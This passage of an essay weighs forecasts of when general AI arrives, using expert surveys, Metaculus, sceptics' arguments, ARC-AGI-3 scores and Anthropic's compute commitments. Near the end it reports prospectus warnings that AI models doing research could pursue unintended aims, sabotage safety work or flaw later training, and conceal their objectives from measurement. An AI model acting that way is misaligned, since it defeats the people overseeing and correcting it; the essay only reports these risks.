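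Most respondents probably don't have a settled date in mind and come up with one based on what the question makes them think about. Surveying more people wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. Grace herself writes that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The survey is a good guide to whether AI researchers consider human-level AI a serious prospect within their careers, but not to whether it is more likely in 2035 or 2060. The trend is more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical. Both dates moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

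### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the superforecasters and the experts both gave a median 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. The superforecasters' conditional date was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The gap is only three years even though one group was chosen for forecasting skill and the other for knowledge of AI, which is mildly reassuring.

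The range from 2039 to 2065 around the experts' date describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree with each other. The institute's summary gives no figure for their disagreement about AGI, but the AI Impacts data suggest that such disagreement can be very large. In Adamczewski's combined results for 2023, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

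The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success help explain why its AGI date is so late. That horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the wave began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, slightly more than one doubling in eight months, but didn't expect eight hours until 2030. A similar proportional increase would then take more than three years. Before the wave closed, METR added Mythos, with a horizon of just over three hours. If horizons kept doubling every four to seven months from Mythos's release, they would reach eight hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027.

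These are medians of separate questions, so no single panelist may have held this combination of views. There could be good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but the 2050 date comes from a panel that was forecasting one, which matters to anyone relying on that date. The superforecasters expected eight-hour horizons by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, yet their AGI date was close to the experts'. This suggests that most superforecasters don't think progress on software tasks will decide when AGI arrives.

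LEAP's definition of AGI also affects its dates. The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20%. The two figures are not exactly comparable, since one is a mean and the other comes from medians. But many panelists seem to think AI could transform society about as much as farming did without meeting LEAP's standard in every desk job, so the panel's late AGI dates don't imply that little will happen before then.

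The wording of LEAP's questions also causes some trouble. Critics of its first report pointed out that one question had asked what panelists would say in the future, but the report presented the answers as forecasts of what would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report. LEAP's AGI question is also about what panelists will agree on in the future, and a majority may take a few years to recognise a system that already qualifies. This could make the forecast dates somewhat later, but hardly by two decades.

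### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their answer at any time. Between autumn 2025 and late July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, from October 2027 to August 2028, while the date for the harder question moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032.

The forecast date for the easier question had moved later about as fast as time passed. A likely reason is that someone has to put one system through all four fixed tests, and AI companies have little to gain from doing so. The harder question probably better reflects what forecasters think about general AI, though it has oddities too.

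Metaculus's forecasters therefore expect general AI about fifteen years sooner than LEAP's panel does. Much of that gap could come from different definitions of general AI. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good professional at most jobs, or cost far more than five times a human wage. People also choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who expect general AI soon may be more likely to do so.

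### Why the later dates could be right

Thousands of people contributed to the later dates, and their individual errors partly cancel because some guess too early and others too late. By contrast, one wrong assumption in the AI Futures Model affects every date it produces. The advantage of having many forecasters is limited, though, because AI researchers read the same papers and news, and the gap between their dates for HLMI and full automation shows that a question's wording can shift all their answers together.

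The strict definitions are a better argument for later dates. LEAP requires AI to master the hardest desk occupation at a limited price, and HLMI requires a machine that can rewire an old house. A trend in software is weak evidence of when either will happen.

Another argument for later dates is that some past forecasters expected AI too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals are still training them. Part of the reason is that radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Forecasters can easily go from predicting that AI will do one task to predicting that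 it will do the whole job.

Failures like these are a reason to leave room for obstacles that nobody has identified yet. They don't show that the current early forecasts are wrong, since the AI Futures Project is extending a measured trend and Simon had none. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034, and a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2045 or not at all. One of his reasons for the very late dates is that he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

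A forecaster's median date depends heavily on how much probability she leaves for unknown obstacles. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that current methods are enough, in which case AGI arrives by 2032. Otherwise some unknown obstacle gets in the way, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the sixty years after that. Her median is 2049. If she becomes more impressed with current methods and raises the 30% to 50%, her median moves 17 years earlier, to 2032, although she has learned nothing new about the obstacle. A difference in confidence of about this size may explain some of the gap between the early and late camps.

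### How far the answers have aged

The usual objection to the surveys is that they are out of date by the time they are published. The respondents behind the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) answered 21 months before AI Impacts published it and eight months before GPT-5 came out.

| Forecast | When people answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
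| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | October 2032 |

All of these forecasts predate the mathematical results of September and October 2026 and METR's assessment of Anthropic in November. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that in the December 2024 survey the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Validating the proof could take years, but if it holds up, the median forecast was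 about 28 years too late. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, so the researchers' HLMI date needn't be wrong by nearly as much, but the error would still show that a large sample of experts can miss an imminent change.

The direction of the revisions is another reason to doubt these forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. If forecasters can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. If it had kept moving at that rate, a survey in November 2026 would have given about 2034. That is a crude extrapolation from two surveys, and forecasts sometimes move later, as the AI Futures Project's did in December 2025.

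A new survey might not change as much as this implies, because LEAP's panel gave similar ratings on average when asked the same question twice. LEAP asked about AI's importance in 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026. METR's 50% horizon for the best models more than tripled over roughly that period, but among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose by only 0.2 points on Silver's ten-point scale and the superforecasters' by 0.4. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by that much. The surveys' age alone therefore can't account for the late dates.

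The news site Cybernews ran a small, more recent poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, surveying 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, these groups made up 66% of respondents. The poll's definition of AGI was much easier to meet than LEAP's, because it only required a system to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. With so few respondents and such a different question, the poll can't show that AI researchers have abandoned mid-century dates.

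In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must have held that view while also saying that AGI would arrive within five years or was already here, which suggests that people can expect AGI soon without trusting current methods to produce it. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Cybernews closed the poll four weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

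## The case for slow change: missing abilities and slow adoption

Some sceptics think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so AI will fall short of human abilities until someone finds a better method. Others expect AI to keep improving but think it will take decades to change the economy, because firms, courts and regulators adapt slowly.

The argument about missing abilities could be right without the one about slow adoption, and vice versa, though people often treat them as one because both imply that change won't come soon. If present methods are good enough but adoption is slow, an AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2028 while most offices still work much as they do today. If the methods fall short but adoption is fast, every office could be using today's kind of AI by 2030 with AGI still decades away.

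### What present methods may lack

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He thinks large language models can't plan in the physical world because learning to predict the next piece of text never teaches them how that world behaves.

One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a fixed chance *e* of going wrong at each word and can never recover, its chance of writing *n* words without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for a thousand words and about one in 20,000 for ten thousand. The calculation is correct, but current models can recover from mistakes. They check their work and fix errors, which is how they finish software tasks that run to far more than ten thousand words.

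LeCun's point about the physical world has lasted better. He often says that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without any training. He would consider it a success if a machine could learn that easily from watching and acting. He hopes to get there with "world models", which predict what will happen next in an abstract summary of a scene instead of predicting word by word. A company could probably build an Automated Coder without any of this, but it matters far more for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work.

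Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, worries more about reliability. When METR's result for Mythos caused alarm in May 2026, he replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. He also wants AI to handle a wide range of tasks, such as watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing the plot sensibly.

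If METR's fitted logistic curve holds at the extremes, Mythos's time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% imply horizons of about half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%. This drop supports Marcus's complaint about the headline number. But if horizons at every success rate keep doubling every four to seven months, the 99% horizon would reach an eight-hour day between summer 2028 and spring 2030. Marcus's stricter standard of near-perfect reliability would then delay things by a few years.

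That calculation's weak point is its assumption that reliability improves as fast as everything else. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, presented evidence against this in a July keynote, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

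The team measured whether a model gives consistent results, still works when its surroundings change slightly, detects its own failures, and avoids disasters such as deleting a company's live database. Ordinary benchmarks miss most of this. An agent could score 70% by always succeeding on the same 70% of tasks, or by failing unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A firm could use the first agent for the tasks it always completes, but the second would be close to useless without supervision.

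Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters and other conventional software around the models. He may be right, but this makes little difference to the forecast dates, because a company that wants to automate its research won't care whether the ability comes from the model or from its tools.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said the agents of the time couldn't use a computer well enough or remember what they had been told, and nobody could employ one the way they would employ an intern. He thought these problems could be fixed, but slowly, based on his years working on self-driving cars, where going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much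 work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. AI had evidently advanced faster in coding than he expected, although that is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't specify what would count as AGI, and it is unclear what "current approaches" covers. AI companies have since made large gains by having models practise on problems with checkable answers and by giving them tools, which a respondent could reasonably count as scaling or as something new. The survey is good evidence that most researchers didn't expect larger models alone to be enough, but it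 provides little evidence of how long it will take to develop whatever else is needed.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shows how little a list of gaps settles about dates. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he named three problems in an April interview:

- continual learning, because a model's underlying knowledge doesn't update when it meets something new;
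- memory, because assistants lose track of information over long conversations and tasks;
- consistent reasoning, because a model that solves hard mathematics can still make elementary mistakes.

Hassabis thinks researchers must solve these problems before AGI arrives, but he still expects it within a few years. He sets a high bar for AGI, and has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. He and LeCun may agree on much of what is missing and disagree only about how hard it is to supply.

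### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark released in March 2026 tests these claims, because its makers built it to find what AI could not do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says the aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written before the launch, described the design as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

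Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a game with many wasted actions scores low. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

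When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% under different conditions, and many people quoted that figure instead.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unpublished | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | Standard | 7.8% |
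| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets the model keep notes it chooses to write, but discards its private reasoning after every move. When OpenAI examined it in July, the harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI complained that its model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarizes a long history, as OpenAI's commercial products do.

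TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at full effort in the standard harness. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% therefore reflects both a better model and better test conditions.

The standard harness is the right one for measuring progress, since every company's model faces the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide what is worth remembering, which is interesting in itself. The adapter better shows what a customer would get. The difference between the two scores suggests that part of the "memory" problem came from how people ran the models, and that ordinary engineering could fix that part.

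The jump under standard conditions counts against the view that these abilities were decades away. Models took about five years to beat the first ARC-AGI test, released in 2019, and about six months to beat this one. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even once models could finish the games. The organisers also found that Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked, in a kind of algebra it invented as it played. These notes are a small world model, built by a system of the type LeCun considers a dead end, though a grid with fixed rules is much easier to model than a real kitchen.

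ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have definite goals, while a lot of real work is unpredictable and has unclear goals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of what tidy benchmarks leave out: tasks that depend on other tasks and other people, goals that change along the way, and results whose quality is disputed even after the work is finished. The games also don't test continual learning in Hassabis's sense. Astra can learn a game's rules and write them down, but its underlying knowledge doesn't change, whereas an employee learns a job over a year of doing it.

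Narayanan's team has been testing agents on work closer to research. They give the agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have worked on for months but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and the original researchers can judge the result. In a September post on Anthropic's automation data, Narayanan wrote that the agents showed limits in creativity and judgement. He added that these limits might be overcome soon, and he deliberately didn't base any of his argument on them. That seems wise after ARC-AGI-3. AI still has real gaps, especially in reliability and physical skill, but their existence today is weak evidence that they will remain in ten years.

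### Why adoption could take decades

The best-known version of the slow-adoption argument would hold even if AI closed all of those gaps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They expect AI's "transformative economic and societal impacts" to arrive over decades (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

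They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software. Researchers first improve the models. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Next, early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, firms and whole industries reorganise. This last stage, adaptation, is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has barely begun even in software. He speculates that it might eventually mean programs written for each team instead of one program for a billion people, and perhaps no separate software companies.

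One obstacle in product development is that a system often has to fail in real conditions before its makers can fix it. A self-driving car has to be tested on real roads, and a booking agent has to be tested on real customers, who may not want to be test subjects. Cotra and Narayanan debate how much this slows AI down in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Safety and law do more to limit the later stages. Some rules forbid useful applications of AI, often for good reasons, and legislators will have to rewrite them. Firms also have to work out who is liable when an agent does damage. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it is general-purpose, it works where mistakes do serious harm, and it runs without a person in control. A firm can automate a narrow high-stakes job with purpose-built software, or let a general agent run unsupervised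 where mistakes do little harm.

A job also contains more than its most visible task. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI mostly speeds up the second stage. In software, Narayanan estimates that this stage, writing the code, is perhaps a third of the work. If it took no time, the job would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. Larger gains require AI to help with understanding customers, planning, testing and taking responsibility for the finished product.

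Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models alone won't overcome the resistance in those outer layers. This is the most disputable part of their case. Accountability is partly a matter of law, and a court may require a human whatever the AI can do. But planning and understanding a customer's needs are abilities that AGI would have under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. To that extent, the argument about slow adoption depends on the argument about missing abilities.

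### Electric motors and the J-curve

Narayanan's main precedent is the forty-year electrification of American factories. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which saved a little fuel. Giving each machine its own motor helped much more, because owners could arrange machines in the order the work required, stop one without stopping the rest, and build lighter single-storey plants without heavy overhead shafting.

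The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity. He attributed much of the delay in electrifying factories to financial causes. A factory with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it, so the new layout spread first in growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway. Electricity also had to become cheap. If the same holds for AI, the pace of adoption will depend a lot on how quickly new firms built around AI can take business from old ones.

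The productivity J-curve, a model by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows how reorganisation can make a useful technology look useless at first. For example, suppose a hypothetical firm with 100 staff produces 100 units a year. It moves ten people off production for two years to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a year, and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return to production, the firm makes 120 units a year with the same staff. Productivity statistics count the ten salaries as a cost but don't count the redesigned way of working as an asset, so they understate productivity during the two years and later show a jump with no apparent cause. Plotted over time, the dip and rise form a J.

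After adjusting for this kind of hidden investment related to computers and software, the three economists found that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

The J-curve also makes the slow-adoption view hard to test. A firm in the middle of a successful reorganisation and a firm wasting money on AI both show higher costs and no gain. Weak productivity figures over the next few years would therefore be compatible with either a boom in the 2030s or no boom.

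### Whether AI can skip the queue

Unlike electric motors, software doesn't need a new building, so early adoption is faster. A firm with computers and an internet connection can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. The supplier can also improve the product for every customer at once, which wasn't possible with installed motors. These advantages do less to speed up adaptation, because offices, like factories, have old investments to protect, including procedures, incompatible records and staff trained to work a certain way.

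Unlike the dynamo, AI could help with the reorganising that its adoption requires. A coding agent can connect old databases, and a language model can draft new procedures and teach people to use them. The better AI gets, the more of this work it can do, so forty years is probably too long an estimate for AI's adoption. Other delays depend on people's consent or on the passage of time. For example, AI can prepare a legal case in an afternoon, but the parties still have to wait for a court to hear it.

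The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. They can use new models in their own research as soon as the models work, with staff who understand them and few outside rules. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026 they produced about eight times as much code per day as they used to, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. If such use leads to a SAR, slow adoption elsewhere won't have delayed it.

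*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay in the newsletter technologik, similarly distinguishes how fast models improve from how fast those improvements affect the economy. It accepts that AI is already helping to build better models and places most of the persistent barriers on the economic side.

Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He thinks AI companies could achieve some form of it in the laboratory, but denies that this would suddenly put people out of work. A forecast of a SAR in 2027 could therefore come true along with Narayanan's forecast that economic change will take decades.

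Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will speed up research very much. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading, and many readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan objected that handing over tasks is several steps away from faster progress. He noted that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but their products have improved only moderately, if at all. He expects people to remain the bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to delegate. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will end up with similar ideas.

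METR's November assessment tested that doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own index. If METR is right that AI caused most of the increase, automating tasks has sped up progress, at least at one company and on the kind of work the index covers. Narayanan's objection would then be too strong as a general rule, though he may still be right about the size of the effect.

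Two of METR's caveats support Narayanan's case. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where he expects AI to do best, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller part. This fits Narayanan's view of AI as a machine with a human operator.

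Other sceptics criticised the finding more directly. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball of OpenAI, mentions two of them, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics complained that the published evidence lacked rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions, and that the company's spending on computing power had been growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in computing power could explain steady progress, but not, by itself, why progress sped up.

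Slow adoption could still delay a SAR by reducing the money available for research. AI companies fund research partly from sales and partly from investors who expect much larger sales later. If customers take decades to reorganise, those sales may come too late to pay for the next few generations of data centres, and research would slow for lack of computing power. How soon this would happen depends on how much the companies have already committed and how long their investors will wait.

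## What AI companies say and what they have staked on it

By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, about half of it after 2030. OpenAI and the largest technology companies have plans on a similar scale. Most of these companies' leaders now publicly predict general AI within a few years. The spending shows they are serious, but it is mainly a bet that sales will grow quickly, and that growth doesn't depend on general AI arriving in any particular year.

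### The leaders' dates

| Who | When | Date given | What is supposed to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | A "country of geniuses in a data centre" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | Perhaps a couple of years | Early versions of "true superintelligence" |
| OpenAI (company target) | October 2025 | March 2028 | An AI researcher that carries out large projects on its own |
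| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Five to ten years | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have, invention included |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | Around 2030 | The same |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028–29 | The same |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI", which does the mental tasks people can typically do |
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | AI smarter than any one person |
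| Musk | January 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | AI smarter than all people together |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | None, but "in sight" | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |

Amodei's "country" consists of millions of copies of what Anthropic calls "powerful AI", each able to do anything a remote employee does through a computer. Powerful AI in this sense is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Legg's minimal AGI is much easier to reach, and he expects a fuller version to take some years longer. Musk and Altman gave no test for the AI they forecast. Altman added that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, but nobody can measure that.

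OpenAI's March 2028 target resembles a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), though a system could complete large projects on its own while OpenAI still relied on people to choose which were worth doing. Altman called the target an internal goal and said OpenAI might completely fail to meet it.

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. In ten months, the middle of his range moved more than four years earlier, from about 2033 to about the start of 2029. Some of that change could come from speaking loosely in interviews, but the forecasters also moved their dates earlier over the same period. Legg, his co-founder, has given dates around 2028 since at least 2011.

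### Reasons to discount these dates, and reasons to listen

Predicting an early date helps a company raise money, because a share in something that will transform the economy in three years is worth more than a share in something that will take thirty. It also helps with recruiting, since researchers want to be there when it happens. Anthropic's pitch to investors depends on a very large market. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the company valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at $40 trillion and in effect treated all of it as potential business.

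But fundraising can't explain all of the dates. Google funds DeepMind largely from advertising profits, so Hassabis has less need than Altman or Amodei to impress investors, yet his dates have moved earlier. Talk of imminent superintelligence can also frighten customers and invite regulation. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable" (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*). Other companies were postponing listings that autumn because markets were falling, so safety may not have been his only reason.

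Company leaders are worth listening to mainly because they see models months before anyone else. They also know how often their researchers have to step in when an AI agent gets stuck. This helps a lot in predicting what the next one or two generations of models will do, but much less in predicting whether AI will learn continually on the job by 2030, because nobody has yet seen a model that can. OpenAI's target for 2028 therefore deserves more weight than Musk's date for AI that outdoes all of humanity.

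People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join an AI company and stay there, so its staff would probably agree that AGI is near even if the unreleased models were unimpressive.

### Paying for compute before the revenue exists

AI companies turn their forecasts into financial commitments when they order computing power ("compute"). A company forecasts what its models will be able to do in two years and how much customers will pay for them, then how much compute it will need to train the models and serve the customers. It has to order that compute now because data centres take a year or more to build and suppliers sell much of their capacity far ahead. Anthropic has to book much of its capacity before it knows what customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains.

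Suppose a firm has $10 billion in annual revenue and plans for it to triple every year. It expects $90 billion in two years and signs contracts for compute that will cost 60% of that, or $54 billion. If revenue only doubles each year, which would be strong growth for most firms, it reaches $40 billion. That is less than the compute bill alone, so the firm could go bankrupt.

Ordering too little is also expensive. If demand quadruples each year, it reaches $160 billion, and the firm has to turn customers away or rent capacity at short notice. Anthropic may have had this problem in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term capacity turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic could easily survive a loss of that size. A firm that can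 survive ordering too little but not ordering too much should order less than it expects to need.

Amodei made much the same argument in his February interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and two more years at that rate would have taken it from roughly $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said he couldn't buy compute on that assumption, because if he committed to spending $1 trillion a year and revenue was $800 billion, nothing could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

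Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying much more if he expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly the revenue would follow. Even if AI discovered new drugs, for instance, companies would still have to test and manufacture them. His purchases are therefore a poor guide to when he expects AGI, because they depend at least as much on when he thinks customers will pay and how large a mistake Anthropic could survive.

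Zuckerberg has argued for the opposite policy. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk, because a company that built for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it came in three. Meta's advertising business makes this a much safer bet for him than for Amodei.

OpenAI's announced plans are larger than Anthropic's. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to press reports, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. That averages about $120 billion a year, down from $175 billion. The two figures could be consistent, since spending that rises every year starts below its eight-year average, but many people took the new one as a retreat.

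Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $410 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. If demand for AI is lower than expected, these companies can use some of the new data centres for other business. The chips are a riskier purchase because newer ones make them obsolete within several years, whether or not AGI arrives.

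### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic set out its plans in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its initial public offering. According to Zvi's summary, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. So the company is asking shareholders to finance the process on which the forecasts of a SAR in 2027 depend.

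A prospectus is better evidence of a company's plans than an interview, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it. American law also gives forecasts in an IPO less protection than forecasts by companies that are already listed. Its risk warnings are harder to interpret, because lawyers include every danger they can think of so that nobody can later claim the company hid it.

Still, some of the warnings are specific to automating research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If those models pursued aims their developers didn't intend, they could undermine the safety work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure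 how well they follow its intentions "may decline". Its plan to hand more research to AI makes these risks worse, because people will have more work to check and less time to check it.

News reports have given several totals for Anthropic's compute commitments. The lowest, $518 billion, came from a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. In October the New York Times counted up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. An amended filing on 2 November listed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations. That excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The filing of 10 November raised the contractual total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

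The contracts vary widely in length. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the ten years to April 2036. It also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to Musk's SpaceXAI, which builds competing models, over terms that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Most of the cloud contracts can't be cancelled, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

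Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year.

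A rough calculation shows how much growth Anthropic needs to pay these bills:

| October 2026 to December 2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments in September 2026 | 132 |
| Money from the November share sales, before fees | 105 |
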